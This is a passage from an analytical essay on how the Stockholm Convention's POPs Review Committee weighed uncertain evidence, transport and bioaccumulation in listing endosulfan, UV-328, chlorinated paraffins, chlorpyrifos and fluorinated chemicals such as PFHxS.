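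The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee's *POPRC-5/5* reflects the compromise. The Committee conceded that the information on human health was "not fully conclusive", although some evidence suggested effects relevant to people. It then decided that endosulfan was likely to significantly harm human health and the environment, "taking into account" that a lack of full certainty should not stop a proposal. It also invited the working group to look for more health data and revise the profile if appropriate.

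This is the broad reading of the clause in practice, since the clause is among the considerations behind the finding itself.

The Committee used the clause to support its finding on human health, but the proposal would have gone forward without that finding, because Article 8 requires harm to health *or* the environment. The environmental evidence was much stronger. Endosulfan kills some fish and aquatic invertebrates at concentrations below one microgram per litre. The doubts about health concerned DNA damage and interference with hormones. Endosulfan was already known to poison people, and the profile cites deaths among farm workers and villagers in Africa, Asia and Latin America. But those people were exposed near the spraying, so their deaths did not result from long-range transport.

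The environmental finding also required some inference. In mountain lakes in California, researchers measured up to 120 nanograms of endosulfan per litre, more than twice the 56 nanograms at which long-term tests found no harm to freshwater fish. But those lakes are next to the Central Valley, one of the most heavily sprayed areas in the United States. In Amituk Lake in the Canadian Arctic, the highest reading was 0.73 nanograms per litre, about 75 times lower than the no-harm level. One member objected that the concentrations in remote wildlife were very low.

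The Committee went beyond the clause in one respect. The clause only stops uncertainty from counting against a proposal, but the risk profile lists uncertainty about endosulfan's other breakdown products among its reasons for global action. Uncertainty alone doesn't make harm more likely, but there was reason to think the missing data would make endosulfan look worse. Few monitoring studies had measured these products, which keep endosulfan's chlorinated structure, and one of them, endosulfan lactone, was about as toxic as endosulfan in long-term tests. The measured residues probably understated the total.

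### The recommendation and the listing

The request for health data drew three submissions, which the Secretariat circulated in the Stockholm Convention's *Adverse effects of endosulfan on human health* (2010). The United States reported no evidence that endosulfan caused cancer or mutations. IPEN and Pesticide Action Network, both campaign networks, wanted the profile to state that there was "considerable evidence" of DNA damage, and cited new studies on earthworms, clover, plankton and liver cells. They also cited changes in hormone levels in rats. CropLife, the pesticide industry's association, wrote on behalf of the manufacturer Makhteshim-Agan. It listed 15 tests for genetic damage, of which 12 were negative, one was unclear and two, both on mouse sperm, were positive. It also cited a review, prepared for the company, that put endosulfan's hormonal effect at 100,000 to a million times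 weaker than that of natural hormones.

A drafting group reviewed all this in October 2010 and concluded that it did not change the 2009 finding, according to IISD's *6th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC-6)* (2010). The extra year of evidence added detail to the dispute about human health but did not resolve it. Probably no health study could have reversed the decision, because the finding also covered the environment. India's complaint about filling gaps afterwards therefore had some merit. In 2025 the Committee refused to adopt the profile on brominated dioxins first and gather data later.

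The risk management evaluation went more smoothly. Ricardo Barra of Chile, who led the work, reported that alternatives looked feasible but that some combinations of crop and pest would need specific exemptions. He repeated that a lack of full certainty should not stop the chemical from proceeding, although the clause does not apply at this stage. Argentina, Zambia and Cambodia preferred to restrict endosulfan under Annex B, and New Zealand wanted elimination without exemptions, but all four accepted Annex A with exemptions. India wanted the Committee to stop work on endosulfan. The Committee voted 24 to 0, with five abstentions, to recommend listing. *India holds on to Endosulfan*, from the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, names Germany, Ghana, Nigeria and China as abstaining, which leaves India as the fifth.

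| Meeting | Question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | Consider the proposal | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| October 2008 | Screening criteria met | 21 | 0 | 3 (India and China did not vote) |
| October 2009 | Hold a vote | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| October 2009 | Adopt the risk profile and proceed | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| October 2010 | Hold a vote | 17 | 2 | 10 |
| October 2010 | Recommend listing in Annex A with exemptions | 24 | 0 | 5 |

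When the COP met in April 2011, India was trying to unite the Asia-Pacific countries against a ban, while African countries were leaning towards a ban with no exemptions, according to a report in The Hindu. Down To Earth's *India softens its stand on endosulfan* reported that India also wanted data on alternatives and a guarantee of funding before any new listing. On the final day, the COP listed endosulfan in Annex A with India's agreement, according to Misra (2011), in *Endosulfan*. An observer from Pesticide Action Network had expected India to block consensus and force a vote, and thought it had agreed in return for the exemptions. These exemptions allowed use against certain pests on certain crops, and the last was due to end in 2017.

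Agreeing committed India to little in law, because it is one of the states that must ratify a new listing before being bound by it. Pressure came sooner at home, where the Supreme Court asked the government within days why there should not be an immediate ban, as Down To Earth's *Endosulfan banned, conditionally* reported.

### What India and the manufacturers objected to

India's main scientific complaint was that the Europeans had "cherry picked" their data. It argued that they had relied on laboratory work and data from temperate countries, used outdated methods, cited unpublished studies and ignored the references that India supplied. France replied that the drafting group could not check India's references because India had not provided the papers, which the Secretariat had asked for in advance. Arndt added that Annex D does not require field data. China also complained about the unpublished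 studies. The Spanish expert presenting the proposal said that members could consult them on request.

It was reasonable to ask for tropical data. The 2009 profile included field studies from India, in which the half-life ranged from 3 to 150 days, always below six months. But most of the endosulfan that disappears from a hot field evaporates. This makes it seem short-lived in the soil while putting more of it into the air, which weakens the case that it stays where farmers spray it. India could have put more weight on where Arctic endosulfan comes from. In the Swiss model, the tropics north of the equator produced 12% of emissions but only 2% of the endosulfan in the Arctic. However, much of India lies north of the tropics, in a band that contributed about 35% of the Arctic endosulfan.

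The Committee discarded as unreliable two estimates of the bioconcentration factor in fish, 11,600 and 5,670. Both were above the threshold of 5,000, and either would have let endosulfan pass the numerical test, so the decision to discard them is further evidence against cherry-picking.

The manufacturers' objections were narrower. In 2008 an observer from CropLife said the Europeans should have compared toxic doses with the levels found far from the source. This was a good point, though the treaty asks for the comparison only where possible, and the Arctic figures gave manufacturers a reason to want it. In 2010 CropLife argued that tests following official guidelines deserved more weight than academic studies that might not follow them. Guideline tests are easier to compare and audit. But the Committee had already noted that companies and regulators design them mostly for pesticide approval,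 and that reviews based on them gave little attention to some long-term effects that matter for a POP.

India's best procedural argument rested on the text of Article 19(6), which allows the Committee to vote on its "recommendations". India maintained that a screening decision is not a recommendation and so the ordinary rule of consensus applied. Nagai answered that screening is part of the process leading to a recommendation and that the treaty overrides the rules of procedure. His reading is more workable, because under India's a single member could stop a chemical at screening, before the Committee reached the stage where voting is allowed. India took the matter to the COP in 2009, but governments left the practice unchanged.

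India also changed its position on delay. In 2008 it insisted that the Committee had no power to postpone a decision, and it rejected a vote. Without consensus, that left no way for the proposal to proceed. A year later it asked for endosulfan to stay at the risk profile stage while scientists gathered more data.

Another objection was that votes would undermine the convention's cooperative character, as the Asia-Pacific region warned in a position paper that CSE published. Supporters of the ban shared some of this unease. An observer from Pesticide Action Network wrote that members were reluctant to vote in 2010 because countries comply more readily with decisions they have agreed to. The reply is that relying on consensus also harms the countries that receive the pollution.

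Each side suspected the other's motives. In 2008 IPEN alleged that a conflict of interest was openly derailing the review. India's member said that he represented the environment ministry, not industry, an awkward defence because members answer to the COP rather than to their governments. India suggested that the Europeans' data might be biased because they had nominated endosulfan. Arndt replied that every member had screened the information. Germany, the second-largest producer, had stopped making endosulfan in 2007, so a ban would cost Europe much less than India. Those interests explain why each side pushed so hard, but they don't affect whether the half-lives were correct.

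### What got endosulfan through

Voting mattered most, because India opposed endosulfan at all three Committee meetings and could have blocked the proposal each time under a strict rule of consensus. In the same month as the 2008 screening vote, governments in Rome considered endosulfan under the Rotterdam Convention, which requires exporters to get an importing country's consent before shipping certain hazardous chemicals. This is a much milder measure than a ban, and the treaty's expert committee had already recommended it, but listing requires consensus and the proposal failed. *India isolated in Rome for playing into industry hands* describes India as the only country blocking it, while Dutta (2008), a campaigner at the talks, mentions objections from India and a few others to endosulfan and asbestos. The comparison is imperfect because the Rome talks were among governments and the Stockholm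 Committee is made up of experts. Even so, the possibility of a vote at the 2011 COP probably made India more willing to settle for exemptions.

The flexible criteria were also necessary for endosulfan to pass screening in 2008. Under the numerical tests alone, it would have failed on bioaccumulation, and no majority could properly have decided otherwise. It might also have failed on persistence if the Committee had ignored endosulfan sulfate.

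The clause was the least important of the three. It had no role at screening. In 2009 it gave members a reason not to wait another year, and it probably helped to win over Japan. But the proposal got 22 of 26 votes, and a two-thirds majority needed only 18. Four members who had not already spoken for Option 1 backed the compromise: Japan, Mauritius, Jordan and Morocco. Even if all four voted yes only because of the clause, the other 18 votes would have been enough. At the same meeting, the Committee could have applied the same clause to short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, but there was no two-thirds majority for those, and they stayed at the risk profile stage.

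## Long-range transport: showing that a chemical travels and that its travel does harm

Article 8(7)(a) requires the Committee to find that a chemical is likely to do significant harm "as a result of its long-range environmental transport". The chemical has to both reach places far from where it was released and do harm there. Endosulfan clearly reached the Arctic, but its highest concentration in Amituk Lake was about one seventy-fifth of a level that had not harmed fish in tests.

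At screening, a party can use separate evidence to show that a chemical travels and that it is harmful, such as measurements from Arctic snow and experiments on laboratory rats. In the risk profile, the committee has to judge whether the chemical does harm as a result of its transport. Suppose members are 95% sure that a pesticide reaches the Arctic, and think there is a 20% chance that it does significant harm if it gets there. The probability of harm through transport is then 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. Two claims that each seem likely may not be enough, since at 70% each the combined probability is only 49%.

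### Evidence for each claim

The most direct evidence that a chemical travels is its presence where nobody uses it. Researchers look for it in remote air, snow and wildlife. They also drill cores from ice and lake sediment, whose layers can be dated, to see when the chemical first arrived and whether the amount grew. This monitoring doesn't show how the chemical got there. Detecting a chemical is also weaker evidence of harm than it once was, because laboratories can now detect extremely small amounts.

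A chemical's half-life in air predicts how far it could travel. Scientists usually calculate the half-life from the chemical's reaction with hydroxyl radicals, short-lived molecules that sunlight produces in the atmosphere. The half-life is inversely proportional to the number of radicals. Computer models combine half-lives with a chemical's tendency to move between air, water and soil. Committee members often cite one such model, an OECD screening tool that estimates how far a chemical will travel and how long it will last. The models work even for a chemical that nobody has looked for in the Arctic, but their results depend on the half-lives and other properties that users enter.

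The usual way to test the second claim is to compare concentrations measured in remote regions with the lowest concentrations that caused effects in tests, or with a safety standard. Regulators set standards well below the concentrations known to do damage, to allow for sensitive species and gaps in the data. An animal that carries more than the standard may therefore be unharmed.

Local sources make both claims harder to prove. If people in an Arctic town use products containing a chemical, finding it in nearby fish doesn't prove that it came from far away. Even if some of it did, the local share may be causing the harm. Suppose a fish carries 10 units, 8 of them from the town dump, and harm begins at 5. The 2 units that travelled would be harmless alone. The treaty does not specify whether the transported share must be enough to cause harm by itself.

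In IPEN's *POPRC19 Interventions* (2023), the campaign network argued that anyone blaming a local source should have to support that claim as rigorously as a claim of long-range transport. It added that local sources do not rule out transport, citing Arctic studies of PCBs (a family of banned industrial chemicals), flame retardants and pesticides. Both points are sound, but they help with the first claim more than the second.

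### UV-328: transport on plastic debris

UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight, raised the problem of local sources in an unusual form because plastic is everywhere and manufacturers had made more than 1,000 tonnes of the additive a year for half a century. Switzerland nominated it, and the Committee screened the proposal in January 2021. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–16 January 2021* (2021) describes the debate.

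Andreas Buser, who presented the Swiss case, argued that UV-328 sticks to airborne particles and travels with them. He did not expect it to travel far as a gas. The OECD tool gave results for UV-328 similar to those for known POPs. Buser also hypothesized that products containing UV-328 become plastic litter that drifts to remote regions, where seabirds eat it and absorb the UV-328. Researchers had found UV-328 in wildlife in remote places, though Buser acknowledged that there were few measurements.

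One legal objection was that Annex D mentions transport through air, water and migratory species, but not plastic. Buser replied that the annex doesn't define transport through water, and that nobody controls the movement of plastic once it is adrift. A government observer thought that accepting this argument would change the criteria without the formal amendment the treaty requires.

Others doubted the facts. CEFIC, the European chemical industry's association, pointed out that UV-328 had been used in many products for decades, which made it hard to tell regional sources from distant ones. It also disputed the figures the Swiss had entered into the model. The American observer called the plastic route highly speculative. Shige Takada, a Tokyo researcher, answered with studies of Tokyo Bay, where plastic pieces one to five millimetres across were escaping the coastal sediment and reaching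 the open ocean. Pieces of similar size had turned up on remote islands.

An industry observer also feared that any plastic additive would now qualify. A member replied that the additive would still have to be persistent, bioaccumulative and harmful. That is true, and those requirements rule out many additives. But if drifting litter is enough to show long-range transport, the transport criterion will exclude hardly any additive in common plastics, and screening will depend on the other three criteria.

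The Committee passed UV-328 to the next stage without objection and set up a group to write guidance on transport. Argentina had said at the start of the week that the evidence was insufficient, but it supported the decision by the end.

The risk profile, which members considered a year later, contained more evidence. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2022* (2022), it cited detections of UV-328 in Arctic seabird eggs and in birds on remote southern islands. In one study, the birds with high concentrations had plastic in their stomachs, while their prey had no matching concentrations, so the plastic was the likely source. Other work found that UV-328 leaches from plastic into water slowly or hardly at all, so much of it could remain in the plastic over a long journey.

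The bird study strengthened the last step of the Swiss hypothesis, in which an animal absorbs UV-328 from plastic it has swallowed. It did not establish where the plastic came from, since a bird could have picked up a fragment dropped on a nearby beach. Takada's evidence on drifting plastic made a distant origin plausible, and the particle route did not depend on plastic litter.

Members reached agreement partly because the drafters removed marine plastic from the concluding statement. The draft had named "aerosols, plastic debris and migratory birds" as transport routes. Some participants preferred the treaty's own categories, which already covered plastic, because floating debris moves by water and a bird that has swallowed plastic counts as a migratory species.

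China's member, Jianxin Hu, still wanted to defer the decision, mainly because of the second claim. He objected that the studies showing harm had used high doses, but then offered to accept the risk profile if it referred to the precautionary approach. The members from Austria, Norway and Belgium agreed to the reference but insisted that no uncertainty required it. The Committee found that UV-328 was likely to cause significant harm through its transport.

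New data therefore strengthened the case that UV-328 travels. The evidence of harm still had the gap Hu had identified between the doses in experiments and the amounts in remote wildlife. Most members thought the existing evidence was enough, and a reference to precaution allowed the main doubter to go along with them.

### What the guidance on transport accepts

Timo Seppälä of Finland led the drafting of the guidance. Three experts wrote summaries of the science, and the first outline drew more than 500 comments. Several participants worried that the word "guidance" might sound legally binding, so in January 2022 the Committee started calling the text a "document".

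Its drafts dealt with plastic more openly than the conclusion on UV-328 did. Seppälä told members in September 2022 that the draft treated plastics as a transport route and noted that they partly protect chemicals from breaking down, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26–30 September 2022* (2022). The draft also distinguished the movement of plastic from the movement of the additives inside it. Hu and the British and American observers urged a focus on chemicals, because the treaty does not regulate plastic as such.

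The draft also supported the Committee's practice of inferring transport from measurements. In January 2022 the chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, cited the draft when he told members that findings of long-range transport were often based on evidence from regions far from production and use. Under this approach, a party doesn't have to prove which route a chemical took, but it may have to address the possibility of a local source.

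In October 2023 the Committee "acknowledged" the finished text on long-range transport. Its *long range environmental transport* decision calls the text a "living document", open to updates as the Committee's practices change. Ramon Guardans, a long-standing contributor to the Committee's work, described the text as a critical analysis of how the Committee had assessed transport for every POP listed since 2004. A member can cite it as precedent, but it does not amend Annex D or require anyone to accept plastic debris as a means of transport in the next case.

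It matters more for the first claim than for the second. During the final discussion, IPEN said that POPs in the Arctic were a concern at any concentration, and endorsed a submission arguing that the convention does not require Arctic levels to exceed toxic thresholds. Article 8 sets no such threshold, but the Committee still has to find that significant harm is likely, and it is hard to explain why a trace amount would cause such harm without comparing doses.

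### Short-chain chlorinated paraffins

Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of chemicals used as flame retardants and to soften plastics, spent far longer than UV-328 at the risk profile stage. The Committee agreed to prepare a profile in 2006, failed to reach a two-thirds majority on it in 2009 and did not adopt it until 2015. It recommended listing in 2016, and the COP listed the group in 2017.

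Researchers had time to collect more data in those nine years, but the Committee's membership also changed. Because of the term limits, anyone who was a member in 2006 would have had to leave, at least temporarily, by 2014, so the approval in 2015 doesn't necessarily mean that new evidence had persuaded the original doubters.

Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, a related group with slightly longer carbon chains, had a much quicker review. They passed screening in January 2022, and the Committee considered their risk profile that September. The British presenter cited models in which they travelled through the air much as the short-chain group did, and measurements from the Arctic, the Antarctic and the Tibetan plateau. Hu asked for an assessment of the risk at the concentrations found in remote regions, but the Committee adopted the profile at the same meeting.

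This difference suggests a change in judgement, at least for close relatives of a listed chemical. It is weak evidence about the short-chain review, because the later proposal could build on the earlier one and had laboratory results showing strong bioaccumulation. The long delay was harmful if the doubts were mistaken. Manufacturers made 1.1 million tonnes of chlorinated paraffins of all kinds in 2015, according to the campaign group Alaska Community Action on Toxics.

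### Chlorpyrifos: detected far away, in small amounts

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that kills by disabling an enzyme that nerves need. It was the first organophosphate to come before the Committee, and pesticides of that class are not usually considered persistent. The European Union nominated it in 2021, when global use had reached about 50,000 tonnes a year.

Researchers have found chlorpyrifos in Arctic air, snow, seawater and seals, and in Antarctic ice, although its short half-life in air suggests it shouldn't travel far. The POPs Review Committee's *Draft risk profile* (2023) gives half-lives in air of 1.4 to 14 hours, depending on the assumed number of hydroxyl radicals, compared with a threshold of two days in Annex D. The OECD tool does not predict long-range transport either.

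A chemical with a short half-life in air can still be detected far from where it was used. In air moving at 20 kilometres an hour, a chemical needs 100 hours to cover 2,000 kilometres. With a half-life of 14 hours, about 0.7% of it is left by then. If 1,000 tonnes had evaporated from fields, about 7 tonnes would remain. Attaching to airborne particles may also protect some of the chemical. Most studies found between almost none and 27% of airborne chlorpyrifos attached to particles, and one recent study found more than 80%. Experiments on eight other pesticides suggest that the attached portion lasts longer, but nobody did those tests on chlorpyrifos.

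In an ice core from Svalbard, the Norwegian archipelago in the high Arctic, chlorpyrifos first appeared in a layer from the 1970s, and deposits peaked between 1995 and 2005 at more than twelve times the initial rate. The researchers suspected that some of it came from Russian farmland north of 60 degrees latitude, which would still be transport across a border, but over a shorter distance than from the tropics. Another team attributed the deposits in Alaskan national parks, which have no large pesticide sources nearby, to winds across the Pacific.

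India's member, Ved Prakash Mishra, argued at screening that the Committee should not infer transport from monitoring until it understood the mechanism. Dawson replied that Annex D joins its tests for transport with "or", so measurements were enough. His reading is correct and makes scientific sense, because if a model predicts that a chemical cannot reach Antarctica and the chemical is in the ice there, the model is incomplete. The proposal passed in January 2022.

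#### The deferral of 2022

The Committee took up the risk profile that September. Members kept returning to persistence and bioaccumulation, although they had already decided those questions. They still disagreed about harm. Caren Rauert of Germany, who had drafted the profile, said everyone agreed that chlorpyrifos was toxic but not that its transport led to adverse effects. Egypt's member, Salah Soliman, said that the source of the chlorpyrifos in remote regions was unknown and that the amounts there were insignificant for health or the environment. Andrew Beyak of Canada thought it might be unclear whether the chemical was harming health in remote areas enough to warrant global action.

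In decision POPRC-18/3, the Committee confirmed that chlorpyrifos met the screening criteria but recorded that it could not agree on the finding required by Article 8. It deferred the risk profile for a year and asked for information on adverse effects from long-range transport. Members deleted the word "significant" from that request because judging significance was the Committee's job.

#### What the 2023 draft added

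The draft for the next meeting included a new compilation of Canadian Arctic data that Derek Muir and colleagues had prepared for it. The draft compared these and other measurements with a proposed European limit of 1.3 billionths of a gram per gram of animal tissue (ng/g), intended to protect predators and people who eat fish.

| Samples | Number | Share with chlorpyrifos detected | Average (ng/g) | Maximum (ng/g) |
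|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringed seal blubber, Canada | 200 | 18% | 0.12 | 4.50 |
| Lake trout muscle, Canada | 186 | 14% | 0.03 | 2.57 |
| Arctic char muscle, Canada | 123 | 16% | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Burbot liver, Canada | 82 | 23% | 0.05 | 8.23 |
| Polar cod muscle, Greenland fjord | 19 | 100% | 3.8 | 23.1 |
| Polar cod muscle, ocean off Greenland | 22 | 100% | 0.9 | 3.8 |

The averages for the Canadian animals were far below the limit, but some individual animals exceeded it. In the Greenland fjord, even the average for cod exceeded it. These figures addressed part of the complaint that nobody had compared levels in remote regions with levels of concern.

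The limit, though, made the results look worse than a comparison with more specific values would have. European scientists had calculated separate values for different animals and for human consumption, then adopted the lowest, for marine shellfish, as the overall limit. None of the Canadian lake fish came near the value for freshwater fish, 44 ng/g. The value for people eating fish and shellfish was 120 ng/g, about five times the highest reading in Greenland. The value for marine fish was 2.2 ng/g, so the fjord cod still posed a risk to predators on the more specific test.

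The case for harm to marine life also depended on the choice of standard. In 1993, researchers measured up to 0.067 billionths of a gram per litre (ng/L) in the Bering and Chukchi seas. That was about 450 times lower than the European Union's existing standard of 30 ng/L, but higher than the proposed seawater standard of 0.046 ng/L. A laboratory test had found no effect on a sensitive marine shrimp at 4.6 ng/L, a hundred times the proposed standard. The highest Arctic measurement was about 70 times lower than that concentration, which is close to the margin for endosulfan in Amituk Lake.

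Several findings supported a wide safety margin. Whales, sea lions and some other marine mammals lack an enzyme that helps land mammals break down organophosphates. Chlorpyrifos also appears to affect the developing brain at lower doses than those that cause its best-known effect on nerves. The European Food Safety Authority could not set a safe level for people because of unresolved questions about brain development and genetic damage. Campaigners took this as support for acting on any exposure, but it doesn't show that every dose does harm, and the probability of harm from a trace amount remains unknown.

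Other evidence pointed the opposite way. Concentrations of chlorpyrifos fell at each step from lichen to caribou to wolves, and again from seals to polar bears, whereas those of a typical POP rise up the food chain. A Norwegian survey in 2017 found no chlorpyrifos in the Arctic air, birds, polar bears or mink that it sampled. According to the draft itself, concentrations in remote wildlife were generally below those that had caused harm in laboratory studies. The draft's summary described harm through transport as "likely", but its concluding statement used only the word "may".

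The Committee adopted the risk profile for chlorpyrifos in October 2023 and decided that significant harm to both health and the environment was likely, according to its next draft evaluation (POPs Review Committee, 2024). In 2024 the Committee recommended eliminating chlorpyrifos, with exemptions for use on certain crops and against cattle ticks, locusts and termites, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The COP listed it in 2025.

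The added data mattered because supporters could use them to point to particular animals above a particular limit. The data did not show harm in those animals, and most of the samples predated the deferral by years. Members who had objected in 2022 could have raised much the same objection in 2023. The decision therefore probably owed less to any single new result than to a changed judgement that exceeding a protective standard in some remote wildlife was enough to make harm "likely".

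### Whether the clause can supply a missing link

Observers appealed to the lack-of-certainty clause at both meetings. In 2022, the Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents Inuit across the Arctic, quoted it and warned that chlorpyrifos was adding to an already large burden of contaminants. A health board from Nunavik, the Inuit region of northern Quebec, asked members not to wait until Inuit got sick. In 2023, IPEN cited the clause and added that the convention does not require a formal risk assessment.

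The clause invoked in these appeals applies to the Committee's work. The Secretariat's legal officer had confirmed this after China suggested, during the 2021 review of Dechlorane Plus, that the clause was meant for governments. Hu instead objected in 2022 that if precaution could settle the matter, every chemical that reached the risk profile stage would go forward.

He was right about a gap in the causal link, but his argument doesn't apply to imprecise estimates. Suppose an animal suffers harm from 10 ng/g of a pesticide. If estimates for the Arctic range from 8 to 80, nobody knows the exact exposure, but most of the range is harmful. Refusing to proceed without an exact figure would demand full certainty, which the clause forbids. If the estimates range from 0.01 to 0.1, the exposure is equally uncertain in relative terms, but every value is at least 100 times below the harmful level,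 so the estimates are not evidence of harm, even under the clause.

The evidence on UV-328 was imprecise about its route to the Arctic. Members broadly accepted that the chemical was there, and they could proceed without knowing how much had come on plastic and how much on airborne particles. The doubts about chlorpyrifos in 2022 were about whether the amounts in remote places did any harm at all. POPRC-18/3 records that members could not agree that harm was likely, and the lack-of-certainty clause did not make up for the missing finding. The clause also cannot explain the reversal in 2023, since it was the same in both years.

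The deferral is evidence of how the Committee uses the clause, not a legal ruling on what it means. Because the Committee was seeking consensus, the deferral shows only that some members were unconvinced. Supporters could also argue that the doubters were in effect demanding certainty. An Austrian observer said it was unclear what additional information would change the doubters' minds. The clause is a good answer to a member who cannot describe any obtainable evidence that would be sufficient.

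The Inuit Circumpolar Council's point about accumulated contaminants suggests one way to make the request more specific. If animals or people already carry nearly harmful levels of other pollutants, a small amount of another chemical could harm them even if it would be harmless alone. Checking this would require measuring the whole mixture and knowing something about how its parts act together. Comparing chlorpyrifos by itself with a single limit, as the 2023 draft did, cannot show whether this is happening. In 2025 the Committee again asked for evidence linking transport to health effects, this time for the brominated dioxins (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

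## Fluorinated chemicals: tests that do not fit and evidence from related substances

PFOS, PFOA, PFHxS and the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids are industrial chemicals in the large family known as PFAS, or "forever chemicals". They have a backbone of carbon atoms that carry fluorine instead of hydrogen. This fluorinated chain repels both water and oil, so manufacturers have used these substances in firefighting foams, carpet treatments, metal-plating baths and floor polish. Some of the treaty's standard tests gave misleading results for the fluorinated chemicals, and many had never been tested at all, whereas committee members' dispute over chlorpyrifos was about what the measurements meant.

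| Chemical or group | Carbon atoms in the chain | Type of acid | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOS | 8 | Sulfonic | 2009, Annex B |
| PFOA | 8 | Carboxylic | 2019, Annex A |
| PFHxS | 6 | Sulfonic | 2022, Annex A |
| Long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids | 9 to 21 | Carboxylic | 2025, Annex A |

PFHxS was the only one of the four that the COP listed without exemptions. The news agency Pressenza (2022) reported that campaigners in the Philippines welcomed this decision.

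### Persistence was not in dispute

The carbon-fluorine bond is one of the strongest in organic chemistry. When fluorine fills every available position on a carbon chain, the chain twists into a helix and the fluorine atoms shield the carbon from attack. Laboratories tested PFOS in sewage sludge, soil and sediment and saw no sign of breakdown, according to the POPs Review Committee's *Risk profile on perfluorohexane sulfonic acid (PFHxS), its salts and PFHxS-related compounds* (2018).

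The Committee had almost no direct evidence on whether PFHxS breaks down, and nobody had published a test of whether microbes in soil or water could degrade it. Researchers had left it in sunlit water on two mountains, for 106 days on one and about 20 on the other, and none of it broke down. The Committee filled the gap in the evidence by read-across, which means inferring an untested substance's properties from those of similar, tested ones. PFOS has eight carbons and does not degrade. PFBS, a close relative with four, showed zero degradation in a test that Japan submitted. PFHxS has the same structure with six, so microbes could degrade it only if they could attack a six-carbon chain but not a shorter or longer one.

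The PFHxS case shows that thin evidence can still make a conclusion close to certain. The Committee had no half-life to compare with the treaty's thresholds, but it didn't need the lack-of-certainty clause to proceed without one.

### Why the tests for bioaccumulation mislead

Annex D's numerical criteria for bioaccumulation suit chemicals like DDT, which dissolve in fat. The fluorinated acids instead attach to proteins, mostly in the blood and liver. Log Kow predicts build-up only in fat, so even a perfect measurement would reveal little about whether these acids accumulate. Nobody can measure it properly for PFHxS anyway, because PFHxS gathers where the liquids meet and forms layers in the flask.

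The bioconcentration factor fails for a different reason. A fish constantly passes water over its gills, and a chemical that dissolves fairly well in water can leave the body through them. The reported values for PFHxS in aquatic animals are all below the threshold of 5,000. Polar bears and people, which have no gills, get rid of PFHxS very slowly.

The Committee had dealt with this problem in the PFOS review. Fish did not concentrate PFOS enough to meet the numerical test, but polar bears, seals and eagles carried far more of it than their prey, and the Committee accepted that as evidence of bioaccumulation. PFOA builds up even less in fish, so its review also relied on data from air-breathing animals and on how long the chemical stays in human blood.

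PFHxS stays there longest. Its average half-life in people is 8.5 years, with individual estimates from 2.2 to 27 years. If someone absorbs a steady amount each day, the quantity in the body eventually levels off at

daily intake × half-life ÷ 0.69,

with the half-life in days. A half-life of 8.5 years is about 3,100 days, so the body ends up holding roughly 4,500 days' worth of intake. Female rats, with a half-life of about two days, hold three days' worth. A regulator who looked only at fish, or only at female rats, would conclude that PFHxS hardly accumulates.

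The POPs Review Committee also had evidence from food-web studies. A biomagnification factor is the concentration in a predator divided by the concentration in its prey, and a trophic magnification factor is the average factor by which the concentration changes at each step up a food chain. For PFHxS, the Committee reported biomagnification factors of 1.4 to 48, including 6.9 to 22 in Arctic species, and trophic magnification factors of 0.1 to 4.3. A trophic magnification factor of 0.1 means that the concentration falls to a tenth at each step, so PFHxS does not build up in every food web.

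Annex D's alternatives to its numerical criteria allow all of this evidence, but they set no threshold for a half-life in blood or for a magnification factor. Members have to judge for themselves whether a chemical leaves the body too slowly. That was easy with a half-life of 8.5 years, but it would be much harder with one of two months.

### Travelling by sea, and in disguise

The only numerical threshold in the transport criterion is for air, but PFHxS travels mostly in seawater. Transport by seawater is slow, but a chemical that doesn't break down can still arrive intact after decades.

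The other route is through precursors, related compounds that break down into PFHxS. Some evaporate, travel on the wind, and turn into PFHxS in the air or after they land. In northern Sweden, researchers sampled a snowpack as it melted and found that the concentration of PFHxS rose over two weeks. They suggested that precursors in the snow were breaking down in sunlight, though they could not be sure.

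Transport by both air and sea would explain the trend in Svalbard's polar bears. PFHxS in their blood fell by about 9% a year from 2003 to 2009, after the American company 3M stopped making these chemicals. The decline then stopped, and the concentration may have started to rise again. The researchers attributed the fall to a drop in airborne precursors, and the later change to PFHxS still arriving by sea. A separate study found rising amounts of PFHxS in Arctic air between 2009 and 2015, which fits this explanation less well.

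Local sources were less of a problem here than in other reviews. Svalbard has firefighting training sites, and researchers found more PFHxS near them, but seawater along the harbours contained only 0.005 billionths of a gram of PFHxS per litre. Polar bears that roamed far offshore had 30–35% more PFAS in their blood than bears that stayed near the coast. If local pollution were the main source, the coastal bears should have had more.

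### What was missing on PFHxS in 2018

Norway nominated PFHxS in May 2017, it passed screening that October, and the Committee adopted the risk profile in September 2018. IISD noted that PFOA and PFOS were on the agenda of the same meeting, so members were considering PFHxS alongside better-studied relatives. Evidence of harm was the weakest part of the case, and the European Union had not evaluated toxicity when it classed PFHxS as very persistent and very bioaccumulative in 2017.

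| Question | Evidence on PFHxS itself | Evidence from relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Does it harm fish? | No studies | PFOS killed offspring after parents lived in water with 0.01 milligrams per litre; PFBS disturbed thyroid hormones across generations |
| Does it weaken the immune system? | No experiments; some human studies linked it to weaker vaccine responses | PFOS, PFBS and others suppressed immune cells in the laboratory |
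| Does it damage the liver? | Yes, in rats and mice | Hardly needed |
| Do precursors turn into it? | Mostly theory, plus field observations | Precursors of PFOS and PFBS break down into those acids |

The evidence of harm was strongest for the liver. Mice that received 3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day had livers 70% heavier than normal, with some dead cells. The other animal results conflicted. Mice had smaller litters in one experiment, but the effect did not clearly increase with the dose, and rats showed nothing similar. Mice given a single dose soon after birth behaved differently as adults, but two other studies, one on rats and one on mice, found no effect on activity. The risk profile suggests that the rats may have excreted the chemical too quickly to be affected, which is plausible but doesn't explain why the second mouse study found no effect.

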